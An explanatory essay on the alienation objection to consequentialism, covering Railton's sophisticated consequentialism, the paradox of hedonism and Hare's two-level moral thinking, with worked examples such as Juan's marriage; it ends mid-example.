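# Sophisticated and self-effacing consequentialism as replies to the alienation objection

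## What is the alienation objection, and what kind of answer can a consequentialist give?

Consequentialism is the view that what is right depends only on how good the outcomes are. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of happiness or well-being. Most consequentialists count the good impartially, so a benefit to a stranger matters as much as an equal benefit to one's own child. The alienation objection is that a person who accepted and lived by such a view would be cut off from the people and pursuits she loves, because she would care about them only for what they added to the total. Its early advocates included Bernard Williams, who put it in the phrase "one thought too many", and Michael Stocker, who imagined a hospital visitor with coldly impersonal motives. Consequentialists usually answer that their theory concerns what makes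 acts right, and that what people should think or care about when they act is a further question.

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Peter Railton illustrates the problem with two people who at first seem to have nothing wrong with them. John is a model husband. When a friend remarks on how well he looks after his wife, Anne, John replies that people ought to help one another when they are especially well placed to do so. He says that he knows what Anne needs because he knows her better than anyone else does, and that helping her is no burden because he is fond of her. He adds that marriage would be awful if people took no special care of those they love. Helen has seen her oldest friend, Lisa, through a long depression. When Lisa tries to thank her, Helen says that Lisa deserved it, that it was the least she could do after all Lisa had done for her, and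 that they had agreed long ago to stick together. Lisa suspects that Helen is being tactful, but Helen means every word.

Neither John nor Helen is selfish or unfeeling. For Railton, the trouble is what their explanations leave out. Anne might have hoped that John looked after her at least partly for her own sake, so that "It's Anne" or "It's my wife" would have been reason enough. In John's account, those facts matter only because of a more general consideration, that he is well placed to help and things go better when people who are well placed to help do so. Lisa has similar reason to feel chilled, because Helen mentions what Lisa deserves, past favours and an old promise, but does not say that she cares about her.

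Railton called both of them alienated. He did not fully analyze alienation, but roughly defined it as an estrangement or distance that results in some loss. Here, both people are estranged from their own affections and from other people. Someone can also be estranged from morality, when its demands seem to have nothing to do with her life. An alienated person may not notice the loss or suffer from it, and she may never have had what she lacks, just as someone who never went to school can lack an education. The loss may not even be bad, since anyone would be lucky to be estranged from some people and institutions. So calling John alienated does not by itself condemn him, but it does raise a doubt about how well he loves Anne, because affection is partly a way of thinking about someone, and John's has become only a feeling that he takes into account.

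Helen reasons in deontological terms, about duties, reciprocity and respect, rather than about the effects of her loyalty. Whatever has gone wrong with the two of them is therefore not peculiar to consequentialist reasoning.

Railton thought it too complacent to reply that morality is impersonal by nature and that John and Helen simply moralise too much. Love, friendship and loyalty are among the main things that make a life worth living, and a morality in irreconcilable conflict with them would be open to doubt for that reason. He also rejected treating closeness as one more good to weigh in moral reasoning. This would not solve the problem, which lies in how the moral reasoner looks at things as well as in what he looks at. John could put a very high value on intimacy with Anne and still be attending to her because of that value.

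### The objection in steps

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) took the central claim of consequentialism to be that there is one ultimate moral aim, that outcomes be as good as possible. The theory gives everyone this same aim. If a consequentialist holds that deception is bad, for instance, then on that view everyone should aim for less deception in the world, whoever does the deceiving. *Impartial value* is value counted the same whoever has it, with no extra weight for one's own family, group or species. A *partial motive* is a concern for particular people, projects or groups because they are one's own. Impartial value concerns how good outcomes are and partial motives concern psychology, so a partial motive can lead to the impartially best result without contradiction. A father who comforts his daughter because she is his daughter may well be doing the most good he can at that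 moment.

In *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism* (2020), Calvin Baker and Barry Maguire use the name Harmonious Act Consequentialism for a view that combines a claim about acts with a claim about motives. The simplest alienation objection takes these two claims as its premises. It runs as follows, where Joe is a close friend and helping him happens to be the best thing you can do.

1. *The claim about acts.* You ought to do something if and only if, and because, it promotes more value than any alternative.
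2. *The claim about motives.* In doing what you ought to do, you ought to be motivated by whatever explains why you ought to do it.
3. So you ought to help Joe, and your motive ought to be that helping him promotes the most value.
4. On any plausible ideal of friendship, the fitting motive for helping a friend is that it will help him.
5. So if you accept 1 and 2, and your motives follow suit, you lack the motive that friendship calls for, and you are to that extent alienated from Joe.

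The objection needs the claim about motives because the claim about acts alone implies nothing about what should move anyone. A person who helps Joe out of plain affection, when helping Joe is best, has done what the claim about acts requires. The claim about motives isn't especially consequentialist either. Someone who combined it with the principle that one ought to repay kindness and keep one's word would act like Helen, who stood by Lisa for the very reasons that made it her duty. Baker and Maguire add that, strictly speaking, people's acceptance of a theory alienates them, since a true theory that nobody believed would not alienate anyone from their friends.

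They also think that this version of the objection "moves too quickly". A silly theory might hold that you ought to do whatever a toy fortune-telling ball picks at random, and ought to do it because the ball picked it. On that theory, Joe's good is no part of why you ought to help him. For the Harmonious Act Consequentialist it is part of why, because the benefit to Joe is some of the value that makes helping him best. So Joe himself is among her motives, and she may even be keener to help him than to help a stranger. If the same gift would do either of them equal good, but she is surer of its effect on Joe because she knows him, she has more reason to give it to Joe.

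But this is not enough for friendship. Her rule is to give people's interests more weight the more confident she is of helping them, so when her evidence about the stranger is slightly better, she puts the stranger first. The friendship matters in her thinking only as part of that calculation. Baker and Maguire suggest that a friend might reasonably hope for more, and they seem right. Her reasoning is very close to what John told his friend, that he is the one to help Anne because he knows her best.

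A consequentialist who wants to keep the claim about motives has one more option. *The Alienation Objection*, an article in an online introduction to utilitarianism, sets out a proposal by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell. In Chappell's view, overall well-being matters only because each individual matters, and talk of promoting it is shorthand for a vast number of separate concerns for separate people. The reason to visit a friend in hospital is then simply that a visit would cheer him up. If someone else needs help more, there is a stronger reason to help them, but it is a reason of the same personal kind. This makes the theory much less cold. However, it 

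gives us direct concern for everyone, and the strength of that concern does not depend on whose friend or wife a person is. "It's Anne" becomes a good answer, but a stranger's name would be just as good, and "It's my wife" still has no weight of its own, so the proposal does not explain partial motives.

The other course is to keep the claim about acts and give up the claim about motives. Railton and Parfit did this, as did the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare in his lecture *Moral Conflicts* (1978). A consequentialist who takes this course judges motives, like acts, by their own effects. For Parfit, the best motives a person could have are those that would lead to the best outcome if she had them. If people who love their friends do more good over a lifetime than people who love only the general good, then love is among the motives a consequentialist ought to want, and step 3 of the argument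 no longer follows.

Giving up the claim about motives has a drawback, because the claim has some appeal of its own. We think it matters whether people do the right thing for the right reason. Someone who rescues a drowning child in the hope of getting into the newspaper has done what he ought, but we think less of him for his motive. A consequentialist who gives up the claim has to explain why acting from love is not a similar fault. She can say that love has better effects than vanity, which is surely true, but the critic wanted to hear that love is the fitting response to a friend, which is different from saying that it is useful.

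### What makes an act right and what one thinks about

This reply relies on a distinction that also applies well outside ethics. A *criterion of rightness* is what makes an act right, whether or not anyone thinks about it. A *decision procedure* is the way of thinking a person uses to choose what to do. For a woman who cannot sleep, the criterion for how to spend the next hour is whether it gets her to sleep. But *The Alienation Objection* observes that insomniacs do not benefit from dwelling on the importance of sleep, and if she checks every few minutes whether she is drifting off, she will stay awake. She does better to follow a dull play on the radio. Getting to sleep is still the standard that makes listening a good idea, and it would also be a reason to switch the radio off if the play turned out to be gripping.

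The insomniac, though, has changed only what she thinks about, not what she wants. She need not care how the play ends. Friendship requires more than that. If a man stopped calculating in Joe's company but still wanted only the greatest total good, he would have found a better strategy for achieving it, and Joe could fairly complain that he was part of that strategy. *The Alienation Objection* observes in a note that many utilitarians recommend rules of thumb and habits as a means to the same old goal, whereas Railton's kind of consequentialist also adopts new goals, wanting some things for their own sake because it is good that he wants them. An answer to the alienation objection has to include this change in goals. A new decision procedure would address John's habit of reasoning about Anne from a distance, but it would not supply the motive she found missing.

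The idea is older than any of these writers. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick defined utilitarianism as the theory that objectively right conduct is whatever produces the greatest happiness on the whole, counting everyone it affects. He warned that accepting universal happiness as the ultimate standard does not imply that universal benevolence is the only right motive, or always the best one. The end that supplies the criterion of rightness, he wrote, need not "always be the end at which we consciously aim". If experience shows that people produce more happiness when they often act from motives other than "pure universal philanthropy", utilitarians should prefer those motives.

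Sidgwick (1907), in the seventh edition of the book, had already given three reasons for expecting experience to show this. Some pleasures come only to people who want something other than pleasure. Nobody enjoys the satisfactions of kindness, for example, without a disinterested wish for someone else's good. People also act more effectively when they concentrate on limited ends. Finally, a fully happy life seems to require interests besides other people's happiness, so it is reasonable to pursue truth, beauty or freedom for their own sakes. Sidgwick's standard remained strictly impartial. It counted the pleasure of every sentient being, including animals and future generations, and he used the effect on happiness to judge how much attention people may give to any of these pursuits.

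Two features of the passage matter for later work on the distinction. First, Sidgwick's permission to act from other motives is conditional. If experience showed that universal philanthropy worked better, other motives would no longer be preferable, and nothing about love itself would prevent that. Second, Sidgwick did not take the distinction as far as it can go. As Railton points out, he held that a utilitarian must think it always wrong to knowingly do anything other than what one believes will most promote universal happiness. On this view, one may act from love only until one sees that doing so would not produce the greatest good. Railton thought Sidgwick "uncharacteristically confused" on the point.

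Railton uses the distinction to describe a "sophisticated consequentialist", who is committed to leading the life with the best outcomes but not to any one way of making decisions. His example is a husband, Juan, who can therefore act directly out of love for his wife. Hare uses the distinction to divide moral thinking in two. The right act is the one that an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses would choose. Human beings lack the time and impartiality to think like that, so they will usually come closer to the right act by following simple principles they have learned to feel strongly about. Parfit considers the possibility that the world would go worse if people were always disposed to do what they believed best than if they had ordinary loves and ambitions. He uses the distinction to argue that consequentialism would then imply that it is wrong to give ourselves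 that disposition, and that this implication would not refute it.

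## How can someone act from love and still answer to impartial value?

Before discussing Juan's marriage, Railton considers an older puzzle about happiness that raises the same difficulty in a simpler form. The puzzle concerns a hedonist, meaning here someone whose one ultimate aim is to have as happy a life as he can. He notices that some people who think less about their own happiness, and who do not treat their friends and projects as means to it, are happier than he is. By his own standard, it seems, he ought not to be a hedonist. Philosophers call this the paradox of hedonism.

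According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradox of Hedonism*, John Stuart Mill concluded after a serious depression in his early twenties that happy people have their attention on something other than happiness. Sidgwick later gave the paradox its name. "Paradox" is a strong word, since people who dive into a pool on a hot day usually get the pleasure they were after. The article concludes that the problem seems to be keeping pleasure in mind too much of the time, a fact about human psychology that a sensible hedonist can allow for.

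Psychologists have found some support for this. In one experiment that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, people tried to make themselves feel pleasure while listening to an emotionally ambiguous melody, and failed. In *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness*, Zerwas, Ford and colleagues (2024) separated two traits that earlier work had combined: regarding happiness as a very important goal, and judging how happy one is. Across five samples totaling 1,815 people, only the habit of judging was associated with lower well-being. Daily diaries suggested that this was partly because people with this habit felt worse about their own feelings during pleasant events. *Does Valuing Happiness Lead to Well-Being?*, a study of 8,331 Dutch adults, found that people who valued happiness more had generally higher well-being, although those who came to value it more were no more satisfied with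 life a year later. Most of this evidence is correlational, and unhappy people may simply check on their happiness more often. Still, it fits the view that wanting a happy life is fairly harmless and that the problem is constantly checking on one's happiness.

Railton's own example is a tennis player whose obsession with winning keeps him from playing his best. A professional tells him that if he wants to win, he must devote himself to the game and think less about how he is doing. He works at this for a long time and finds he likes being absorbed in the play. His results improve, and he would have given up the new approach if they had not, but he now plays tennis more for its own sake. He still knows he wants to win, but he no longer tells himself that winning is all he cares about, and if that thought came back he would see it as his old, unhelpful attitude. Unlike the insomniac with her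 radio play, he has come to love something he did not love before.

The distinction between two kinds of hedonism explains what has happened. *Subjective hedonism* is the view that one should, whenever possible, try to work out which act seems likely to contribute most to one's happiness, and act accordingly. *Objective hedonism* is the view that one should do what would in fact contribute most to one's happiness, even when this means not thinking about happiness at all. A *sophisticated hedonist* aims at the happiest life available to him but is not committed to subjective hedonism. He might begin by studying happy people who resemble him. If their loyalty to their friends helps make them happy, he will have to become a loyal friend himself, since merely seeming loyal is not what makes them happy. This may take deliberate effort at first and come naturally later. If his friendships got worse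 or he became less happy, he would reconsider.

Railton says that such a person's motives should meet a *counterfactual condition*, a condition about what he would do if things were different. He may do many things for their own sake or for the sake of other people, but he would not act as he does if doing so kept him from leading the happiest life he could.

Tennis is only one part of a life, while the aim of being as happy as possible covers all of it. Railton uses the example of Ned to show that other motives can survive alongside such a broad aim. Ned has expensive tastes, a second marriage and children close to college age, so he tries to earn as much as he can. He chooses his work and investments for their return, but he does this partly to look after his children, so the return is not all he cares about. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because Ned wants money partly for his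 children's sake, whereas the sophisticated hedonist sought out loyal friendships for the sake of his own happiness. A friend might well mind having been sought out for that reason.

### Ends, and how firmly one holds them

One might object that a man who would end a friendship if he found he would be happier without it does not value his friend for the friend's own sake.

Railton answers that the objection confuses valuing something as an end with putting it before everything else. If valuing someone as an end required putting them first, a woman could not love both her husband and her child for their own sakes, because at most one of them can come first when their needs conflict. "Strength is not the same as structure", he writes. A commitment's structure is how it gives a person reasons, and its strength is how those reasons weigh against others. When someone is committed to another person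 as an end, that person gives them, among other things, reasons to act that do not depend on any further concern. The fault in John's attitude to Anne was one of structure, because "It's Anne" gave him no direct reason to do anything. He could have loved her directly and still sometimes have thought that a stranger's need was greater.

Ordinary attachments also depend on circumstances. Friends drift apart when one moves away or becomes too predictable, and a life's project can prove less absorbing than it looked. We do not usually conclude that the friendship was a sham or the person never cared about the project. A relationship that would end at the slightest change might be better called infatuation than love, but discovering that two people would be better off apart is not a slight change. Railton puts this as "contingency is not expendability". A sensible hedonist will not keep recalculating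 the value of his marriage, or leave it because another arrangement looks better this week, since commitments revised so readily do not bring the deeper satisfactions he is after.

This seems right, but much depends on what the commitment is contingent on. A woman may accept that her husband would leave her if she became cruel, but be hurt to learn that he would leave if he could be rather happier with someone else. Railton acknowledges this difficulty in a note, where he leaves open whether commitments that depend on one's own happiness belong in the happiest lives. The moral version of his view does not depend on the answer, because Juan's commitment is contingent on something other than his own happiness.

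### Juan's marriage

Railton needs an account of what is good to say what would count against Juan's way of life. He rejects the classical utilitarian idea that only happiness is good in itself. One reason is the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give a person any experiences she wanted while cutting her off from the world. Most people recoil from it, which suggests that we care about what we actually do and are, not only how life feels. His tentative list of goods includes happiness, knowledge, purposeful activity, autonomy, solidarity, respect and beauty. These have different weights, and none takes absolute priority. The right act is the one that contributes most to their weighted sum in the long run.

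With a list like this, Juan can regard his marriage as one of the things that make the world good, and not only as a source of pleasant feelings. Each friendship is valuable as an instance of friendship, not as a means to it, just as a happy afternoon is an instance of happiness. But the list does not by itself give Juan a reason to favour Linda, since other people's marriages are valuable for the same reason as his. Like the other goods, closeness can be outweighed. Railton mentions overprotective spouses and parents who favour one child, and thinks that a little distance from strong feeling can be part of real affection.

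Juan, like John, seems a model husband. When a friend remarks on how much he does for his wife, he says, "I love Linda. I even like her." Doing things for her means a lot to him, and after all they have been through it is almost a part of him. The friend, who knows Juan is principled, asks about the needier people he could be helping. Juan replies that the world is better when people can have a relationship like theirs, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who was in greatest need. He agrees that family cannot always come first. But he adds that people who try to save the world by themselves burn out or lose touch, and that those who keep going usually fit the work into a life that does not make them miserable.

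John could have said much of what Juan says, but the general good has a different place in each man's thinking. John offered it as his reason for looking after Anne. Juan looks after Linda because he loves her, and he mentions the general good only when someone asks him to defend his life as a whole. His motives still meet a counterfactual condition like the hedonist's. He does not ordinarily act for the sake of doing right, but he would seek to lead a different sort of life if he thought his own was morally indefensible. This condition applies to the kind of life he leads, and it does not require him to work anything out before he buys Linda a present.

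Railton admits that Juan is somewhat alienated from Linda, since he is not so lost in love that he forgets his responsibilities to everyone else. But Railton doubts that this takes anything of human value from the marriage, or that overhearing Juan would sadden Linda as overhearing John might sadden Anne. A critic who thinks Juan's love is defective because it is contingent would have to show that this kind of contingency would destroy the relationship. The contingency depends on Juan's moral character, and people often love each other partly for their character. Juan avoids another kind of alienation, in which people cut themselves off from the wider world by refusing to ask how their lives look from outside their own small circle.

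Much depends on how Linda would take it, and here Railton relies on the reader's sympathy with the example. We can easily imagine a Linda who is glad to have married a man with a conscience, but we can also imagine one who wishes he had never needed to ask the question. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that the conditions governing such a relationship are themselves a problem, even when the consequentialist's motives are not.

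It is also unclear how the condition would operate. If Juan had an overriding desire to have whatever character was best, and acted on it whenever he could, his love would look like a means of satisfying that desire. Chappell (2017), in *Fittingness Objections to Consequentialism*, suggests reading the condition instead as a kind of background monitor in a person's mind. In his example, Sophie, a sophisticated hedonist, answers when a distraught friend rings at three in the morning, although it makes her less happy, and the monitor does nothing. It intervenes only if it becomes clear that the friendship as a whole is bad for her happiness. It then gradually changes her desires, and she acts on the changed desires rather than on a reason supplied by the monitor.

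This helps explain how a person could meet the condition without always having it in mind. But it makes Juan sound less reflective than he is, since he is ready to answer his friend's questions and cares about being able to. Perhaps he has both a background sense that something may be wrong and a willingness to think about it when it arises.

Chappell doubts that someone who had fully taken utilitarianism to heart would be like this. He imagines a demon who will torture innocent people unless a sophisticated utilitarian comes to desire their suffering for its own sake. Her monitor would give her that desire, which would spare them the torture. But the desire would still be vicious, and its object would still be bad by utilitarian standards. A motive can therefore be useful without being appropriate to its object. Railton can accept this, because he gave up the claim about motives, but it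 leaves open whether Juan's love is the fitting response to Linda.

### When thinking about the good gets in the way

Railton divides consequentialism as he divided hedonism. *Subjective consequentialism* is the view that whenever people face a choice, they should try to determine which available act would most promote the good, and then try to do it. *Objective consequentialism* is the view that an act is right if it would in fact promote the good more than any other available act. A *sophisticated consequentialist* like Juan is committed to the life objective consequentialism favours, but need not try to live as subjective consequentialism requires. Railton states the objective view in terms of actual outcomes, though he thinks nearly the same argument would work with expected ones.

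A commitment to the best outcome can be a reason not to aim at it. Emergencies are the simplest case. When a child falls into a river, the best outcome may require a bystander to act before she has time to compare outcomes, so she has reason to make herself the sort of person who helps at once. Many other choices, such as which shoelace to tie first, are too trivial to be worth any thought.

The time that thinking takes also creates a regress. Before deliberating about what to do, a careful consequentialist might want to know how long it would be best to spend on it. But that is a decision too, so he must first decide how long to spend on that, and so on without end. Railton's solution is that people can develop a settled tendency to give a decision more or less time depending on how important it seems, how much they know and how predictable the outcome is, so they don't have to ask how long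 to deliberate. Chappell adds that a competent person needs a reliable way of noticing when a situation is unusual enough to call for careful thought, because nobody can deliberate each time about whether to begin deliberating.

In other cases there is plenty of time, but thinking itself does the harm. A timid employee deserves a raise but knows that he will lose his nerve if he deliberates about asking for one. A self-conscious man at a party will not act naturally if he keeps wondering how to. A tightrope walker risks losing her concentration if she reflects on how valuable it is. Railton adds John to these examples because John's readiness to look at everything in terms of its consequences keeps him and Anne from having things that he himself would agree are very important.

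These cases are good evidence against subjective consequentialism, but the employee, the rescuer and the insomniac keep the same aim and change only how they pursue it. The tennis player is the only model for how John could come to care about Anne in a new way.

Railton argues that a theory can guide people without recommending any one way of thinking. He says that it gives them a definite standard, and that finding out which habits of thought best meet it is a hard empirical question. A consequentialist who recommended constant calculation regardless of its effects would contradict himself.

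### The trip to see Linda

The sophisticated consequentialist has good reason to acquire habits that will sometimes mislead her. A person who helps at once in emergencies, for example, will occasionally do something that a moment's thought would have prevented. If she does more good with the habit than without it, she should keep it, though the mistakes it causes are still wrong. Railton goes further, arguing that it can be best to have a character that sometimes leads one to knowingly do less good.

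Suppose Juan and Linda have a commuting marriage and normally see each other every other week. One week she seems a bit depressed and harried, and he decides to make an extra trip to be with her. If he stayed at home, he would save a fairly large sum, which he could send to the charity Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. This might do more good overall, even counting Linda's low spirits, Juan's guilt and any harm to the marriage. Juan knows this, and he could stay at home and send the money if he tried, but he goes to see Linda.

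According to objective consequentialism, the trip is wrong. But if Juan had been the kind of man who would stay home and write the cheque, he would have been less devoted to Linda, and he might then have done less good over his life, perhaps because he would have become more cynical and self-centred. Of all the characters he could have had, the one that leads him to visit Linda may be the best. A consequentialist could then think that Juan ought to have this character, and even to encourage it in himself, although it will sometimes lead him to do what he knows is wrong. Railton's answer to Sidgwick is therefore that a consequentialist can condemn an act without condemning the character that led to it.

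The argument depends on a difference between the acts and the characters open to Juan. In Railton's sense, an act is available to someone who would succeed in doing it if he tried, so writing the cheque is available to Juan. But he cannot have a character that keeps all his devotion to Linda and makes an exception in just those weeks when the money would do more good, because people can shape themselves only so finely. Railton asks us to suppose that staying at home once would leave Juan's character as it was. If it would damage his love for Linda, that damage would count against staying at home, which might then not be the better act.

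The table uses invented numbers to compare two whole characters over ten years. Each figure is an amount of good, no matter who receives it.

| Choices over ten years (invented figures) | Devoted Juan | Less devoted Juan |
|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks when the fare would do more good as a gift | Visits Linda: 20 × 4 = 80 | Gives the money away: 20 × 10 = 200 |
| 500 everyday occasions in the marriage | 500 × 3 = 1,500 | 500 × 2 = 1,000 |
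| 200 chances to help people outside the marriage | 200 × 5 = 1,000 | 200 × 4 = 800 |
| **Total** | **2,580** | **2,000** |

Devoted Juan does the wrong thing in each of the 20 weeks, and each trip loses 6 units of good, or 120 in all. He gains 700 units on the other two lines and finishes 580 ahead. A man with his warmth who also gave the fare away would reach 2,700, but by hypothesis Juan cannot become that man. The comparison is based on how much good each character does, not how many right acts it produces. Someone who gets a hundred small choices right and one very large one wrong may do less good than someone with the opposite record.

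Different numbers could easily change the result. With 117 such weeks instead of 20, and everything else the same, the less devoted Juan would come out slightly ahead. He would also come out ahead if being less devoted to his marriage made him better at helping other people. If each of his 200 chances to help outsiders produced 7 units rather than 4, his total would be 2,600.

Railton says only that devotion like Juan's may be the best character he could have. *The Alienation Objection* observes that trying to withdraw from loved ones would risk severe depression, which would hardly help anyone do more good. That is a strong reason to keep one's attachments. But Juan could love his wife and still be somewhat readier to send the money, and it is much less obvious that this would make him cynical. The argument shows that a consequentialist can approve of a character that leads to known wrongdoing.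 The example does not settle the psychological question of whether she should approve of exactly as much partiality as most people feel.

Railton accepts that his view is demanding, and that how much it disrupts a person's life depends on how badly off others are, what institutions exist and what everyone else is doing. If a disaster struck a country with no organised relief, people far away might have to drop everything to help. If the country had a properly funded relief service, they might only get in the way. He concludes that a consequentialist will often do better to support good institutions than to try to save the world alone, and that people cannot keep up that kind of work unless their own lives are bearable. This gives Juan some room for his marriage, and he would have more in a fairer world.

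Many readers will still feel that Juan was right to go. Railton replies that calling the trip wrong means only that a better act was available. The trip may still have had a good deal of merit, and whether anyone should blame Juan for it is a separate question. Railton also suspects that we are reacting to the sort of person who would have stayed at home. A man who could calmly write a cheque while his wife was miserable might be too distant or too righteous to be very appealing, and a consequentialist can agree. Parfit reached a similar verdict about a mother he called Clare, who acts from love for her child.

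### Why not change the standard?

Some consequentialists would avoid the awkward verdict by changing their account of what makes an act right. Rule consequentialists hold that an act is right if it conforms to the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good. These might well include a rule about looking after one's spouse, in which case Juan did nothing wrong. Railton rejects this approach because other people may not accept the best rules, and being the only one to follow them could then be disastrous. He finds it no more plausible than the maxim that justice must be done though the heavens fall.

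Railton objects similarly to the philosopher Robert Adams's proposal that our duty is to do whatever the most useful kind of conscience would demand of us. That conscience may sometimes demand an act that is not the best one available, and Railton thinks such an act would be wrong. He assesses Juan's character and Juan's trip separately, each by what does the most good. On this view, a man with the best character he could have will sometimes knowingly do wrong.

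Railton later gave the word "wrong" a smaller role. *How thinking about character and utilitarianism might lead to rethinking the character of utilitarianism* (1988) sets out what he calls valoric utilitarianism, which evaluates acts, motives and characters directly by the value they realise. As the blog post *Valoric Consequentialism* (2008) explains, its basic judgements are about better and worse, and the line between right and wrong has no fundamental significance. One could then say that Juan's trip was worse than the gift would have been and that his character is better than the alternatives. Although this doesn't get the village its well, it sounds less paradoxical than saying that he ought to be the sort of man who does wrong.

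### Better lives without the condition

Juan is devoted, but he would try to change his life if he came to think it morally indefensible. People who lack even this much concern for the moral standard might meet it better.

Railton admits as much in the case of hedonism. The happiest people may be those who would knowingly choose a less happy life over a happier one because it contained more of something else they valued. Such people reject hedonism even in its sophisticated form. A sophisticated hedonist who wanted to be as happy as they are might therefore have reason to stop believing in hedonism. Railton argues that this would not refute objective hedonism, since the hedonist would be changing his beliefs to meet its standard.

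Chappell adapts an example from Parfit. In a society of egoists, some people make themselves openly disposed to carry out their threats at any cost to themselves. One of them straps a bomb to his chest and threatens to blow up himself and his victim unless the victim obeys. He will leave alone anyone who is plainly disposed to ignore every threat, because threatening that person would only get him killed. Sophie cannot protect herself this way. Once she had been threatened, ignoring the threat would be disastrous for her happiness, so the monitor in her mind would change her disposition and she would give in. The bomber knows this and can safely choose her. She would be happier without the monitor, but then she would no longer be a sophisticated hedonist.

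The same could be true of consequentialism. In Railton's extreme case, a demon punishes humanity for failing to follow a Kantian morality, which would give sophisticated consequentialists reason to become Kantians. An ordinary relationship could provide a similar reason. Perhaps Linda would be happier, and strangers no worse off, if no argument about the wider world could disturb Juan's love for her. Juan would then have an impartial reason to become someone who no longer met the counterfactual condition.

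## How does Hare divide everyday moral thinking from critical thinking, and can one person do both?

Juan's commitment to the general good shows mostly in what he would do if things were different. Hare expected people to think about the general good more directly, though only some of the time. He came to this view through a puzzle about conflicting duties. In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare imagines that he has promised his children a picnic on the river at Oxford when a lifelong friend turns up from Australia, free for one afternoon and hoping to see the colleges. He ought to keep his promise and to show his friend round, but he cannot do both. Suppose he decides that, all things considered, he should go with his friend. A decent father would still feel bad about the picnic, and not only as he would if rain had stopped it. Part of him would think he was doing what he ought not to do.

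Hare calls this feeling compunction. In a more serious example, he is smuggling a young woman out of East Germany in his luggage because the police there would force her to inform on her father. When the border guards ask what is in the trunk, he lies. He is sure that he ought to lie, but he still feels guilty. Hare says he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt.

Hare explains such cases with his *two-level view* of moral thinking, which he worked out fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the *intuitive level*, people rely on fairly simple principles that they have learned and come to feel strongly about. At the *critical level*, they set those principles aside and work out what would be best for everyone affected, either to settle a hard case or to decide which principles to live by and teach. The smuggler's guilt comes from a principle he was brought up on, and his conviction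 that he should lie comes from critical thinking.

Intuitive principles have to be simple because nobody could learn one with hundreds of exceptions, and because a very detailed principle would hardly ever apply twice. Hare compares a person who made every moral decision from scratch to a driver who had forgotten how to drive and had to work out at each moment what to do with the wheel and the brake. Firm principles also protect people from their own bias. A man in trouble can easily persuade himself that a lie would help him a lot and hardly hurt anyone, but he is less likely to act on that thought if lying disgusts him. Hare therefore disliked calling these principles "rules of thumb", since a navigator uses a rule of thumb to save time and feels no guilt when he drops it.

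Hare thought that the meaning of the word "ought" was enough to show how critical thinking must go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that he started from two features of moral judgements. They are prescriptive, so anyone who sincerely judges that something ought to happen wants it to happen. They are also universal, so anyone who makes one must judge any exactly similar case in the same way, whoever is in it. If a creditor thinks he ought to have his debtor put in prison, he must accept that he should go to prison himself if he were in the debtor's position, with the debtor's wishes. Hare adds that if the creditor fully understands how much the debtor wants to stay free, he will now want just as strongly not to go to prison if he were in that position. The same holds for everyone else his act affects, so he ends up with all their preferences as well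 as his own. He can then prescribe for all these positions only what satisfies the preferences best overall, allowing for their strength, which is what preference utilitarianism requires.

The argument met considerable scepticism. Thomas Nagel, who reviewed the book in the London Review of Books, objected that a universal principle could allow each person to give extra weight to his own concerns. "Parents should put their own children first" names nobody, and a mother can prescribe it for all parents, including those whose children compete with hers. To rule it out as a basic principle, Hare needs the further premise that everyone's preferences count equally, and Nagel seems right that this is a moral intuition rather than a point of logic. But the division into levels does not depend on the argument from "ought", so a consequentialist who accepts impartial value for some other reason can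 still adopt the division.

### Archangels and proles

Hare explains how the levels fit together by imagining two beings who each think at only one of them. The archangel is a superhuman critical thinker whose choices set Hare's standard of right action. He sees at once every feature of a situation and the consequences of every option, and he forms a principle for it that he could accept whichever of the people involved he was going to be. He does not need good habits or moral feelings. The prole, named after the lower class in George Orwell's *1984*, cannot think critically even when he has plenty of time. He lives by principles he has picked up from other people. When two of them conflict, he cannot decide between them or question whether he learned the right ones.

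Hare thinks everyone is partly an archangel and partly a prole, to different degrees and at different times. A woman may think carefully one weekend about what she owes her ageing father, but have only habit to rely on when he rings for the third time on Monday night. People cannot all be proles all the time, because somebody has to choose the principles. If no human being could do it, Hare says, we would have to suppose that God did it for us and told us the results through our consciences.

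In Hare's view, the best principles are those whose acceptance would bring people's acts closest to what an archangel would do. Accepting a principle can have different effects from following it perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with adultery. A principle that allowed it when a marriage was already breaking up might do more good than a flat prohibition if everyone applied it correctly. But people prone to making excuses would too often decide that their marriages were breaking up, so the flat prohibition may be better to teach.

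Hare also insists that we should judge principles by the cases people are likely to meet. Suppose that seat belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increase it in the other 5 per cent, as when a car catches fire and an unbelted driver would have been thrown clear. It is then sensible to wear one always, though Hare accepts that we must consider how large the effects are as well as how likely, since a few deaths could outweigh many bruises. He thinks that critics of utilitarianism ignore all this when they invent a sheriff who can do the most good by hanging an innocent man in perfect secrecy. Hare and Nagel agree that we are right to be horrified, because in the world we live in people need a horror of killing the innocent.

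In the lecture *Hare and Moral Thinking*, LeBon identifies three occasions on which, according to Hare's book, someone should stop relying on her intuitions, and explains why intuition is not enough on each.

- *Her principles conflict.* She cannot follow both, and consulting her intuitions will not help, since they are what produced the conflict.
- *The situation is new to her.* It may differ in some important way from the situations for which she learned her principles.
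- *She is examining the principles themselves.* Everyone needs at some point to ask whether their upbringing was a good one, and it would be circular to answer by appealing to feelings that the same upbringing produced.

Even on these occasions she needs time to think and some confidence in her own impartiality. Hare offers no rule for how much confidence is enough. He says that this depends on each person's powers of thought and character, and that it is not a philosophical question. That is reasonable, but in practice a biased person is badly placed to judge her own bias. She also has to notice that a situation is new, usually by intuition, before she can think critically about it.

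### A parent's loyalty

Yahata (2014), in *An Introductory Study of the Problems of Judgment in Ethics (4)*, notes that Hare's intuitive principles include some that belong to particular roles. One such principle might be that parents should look after their own children first. A doctor named Nora, for example, might have grown up with this principle and feel it strongly. When her daughter wakes in the night, Nora goes to her without wondering whether some other child needs her more.

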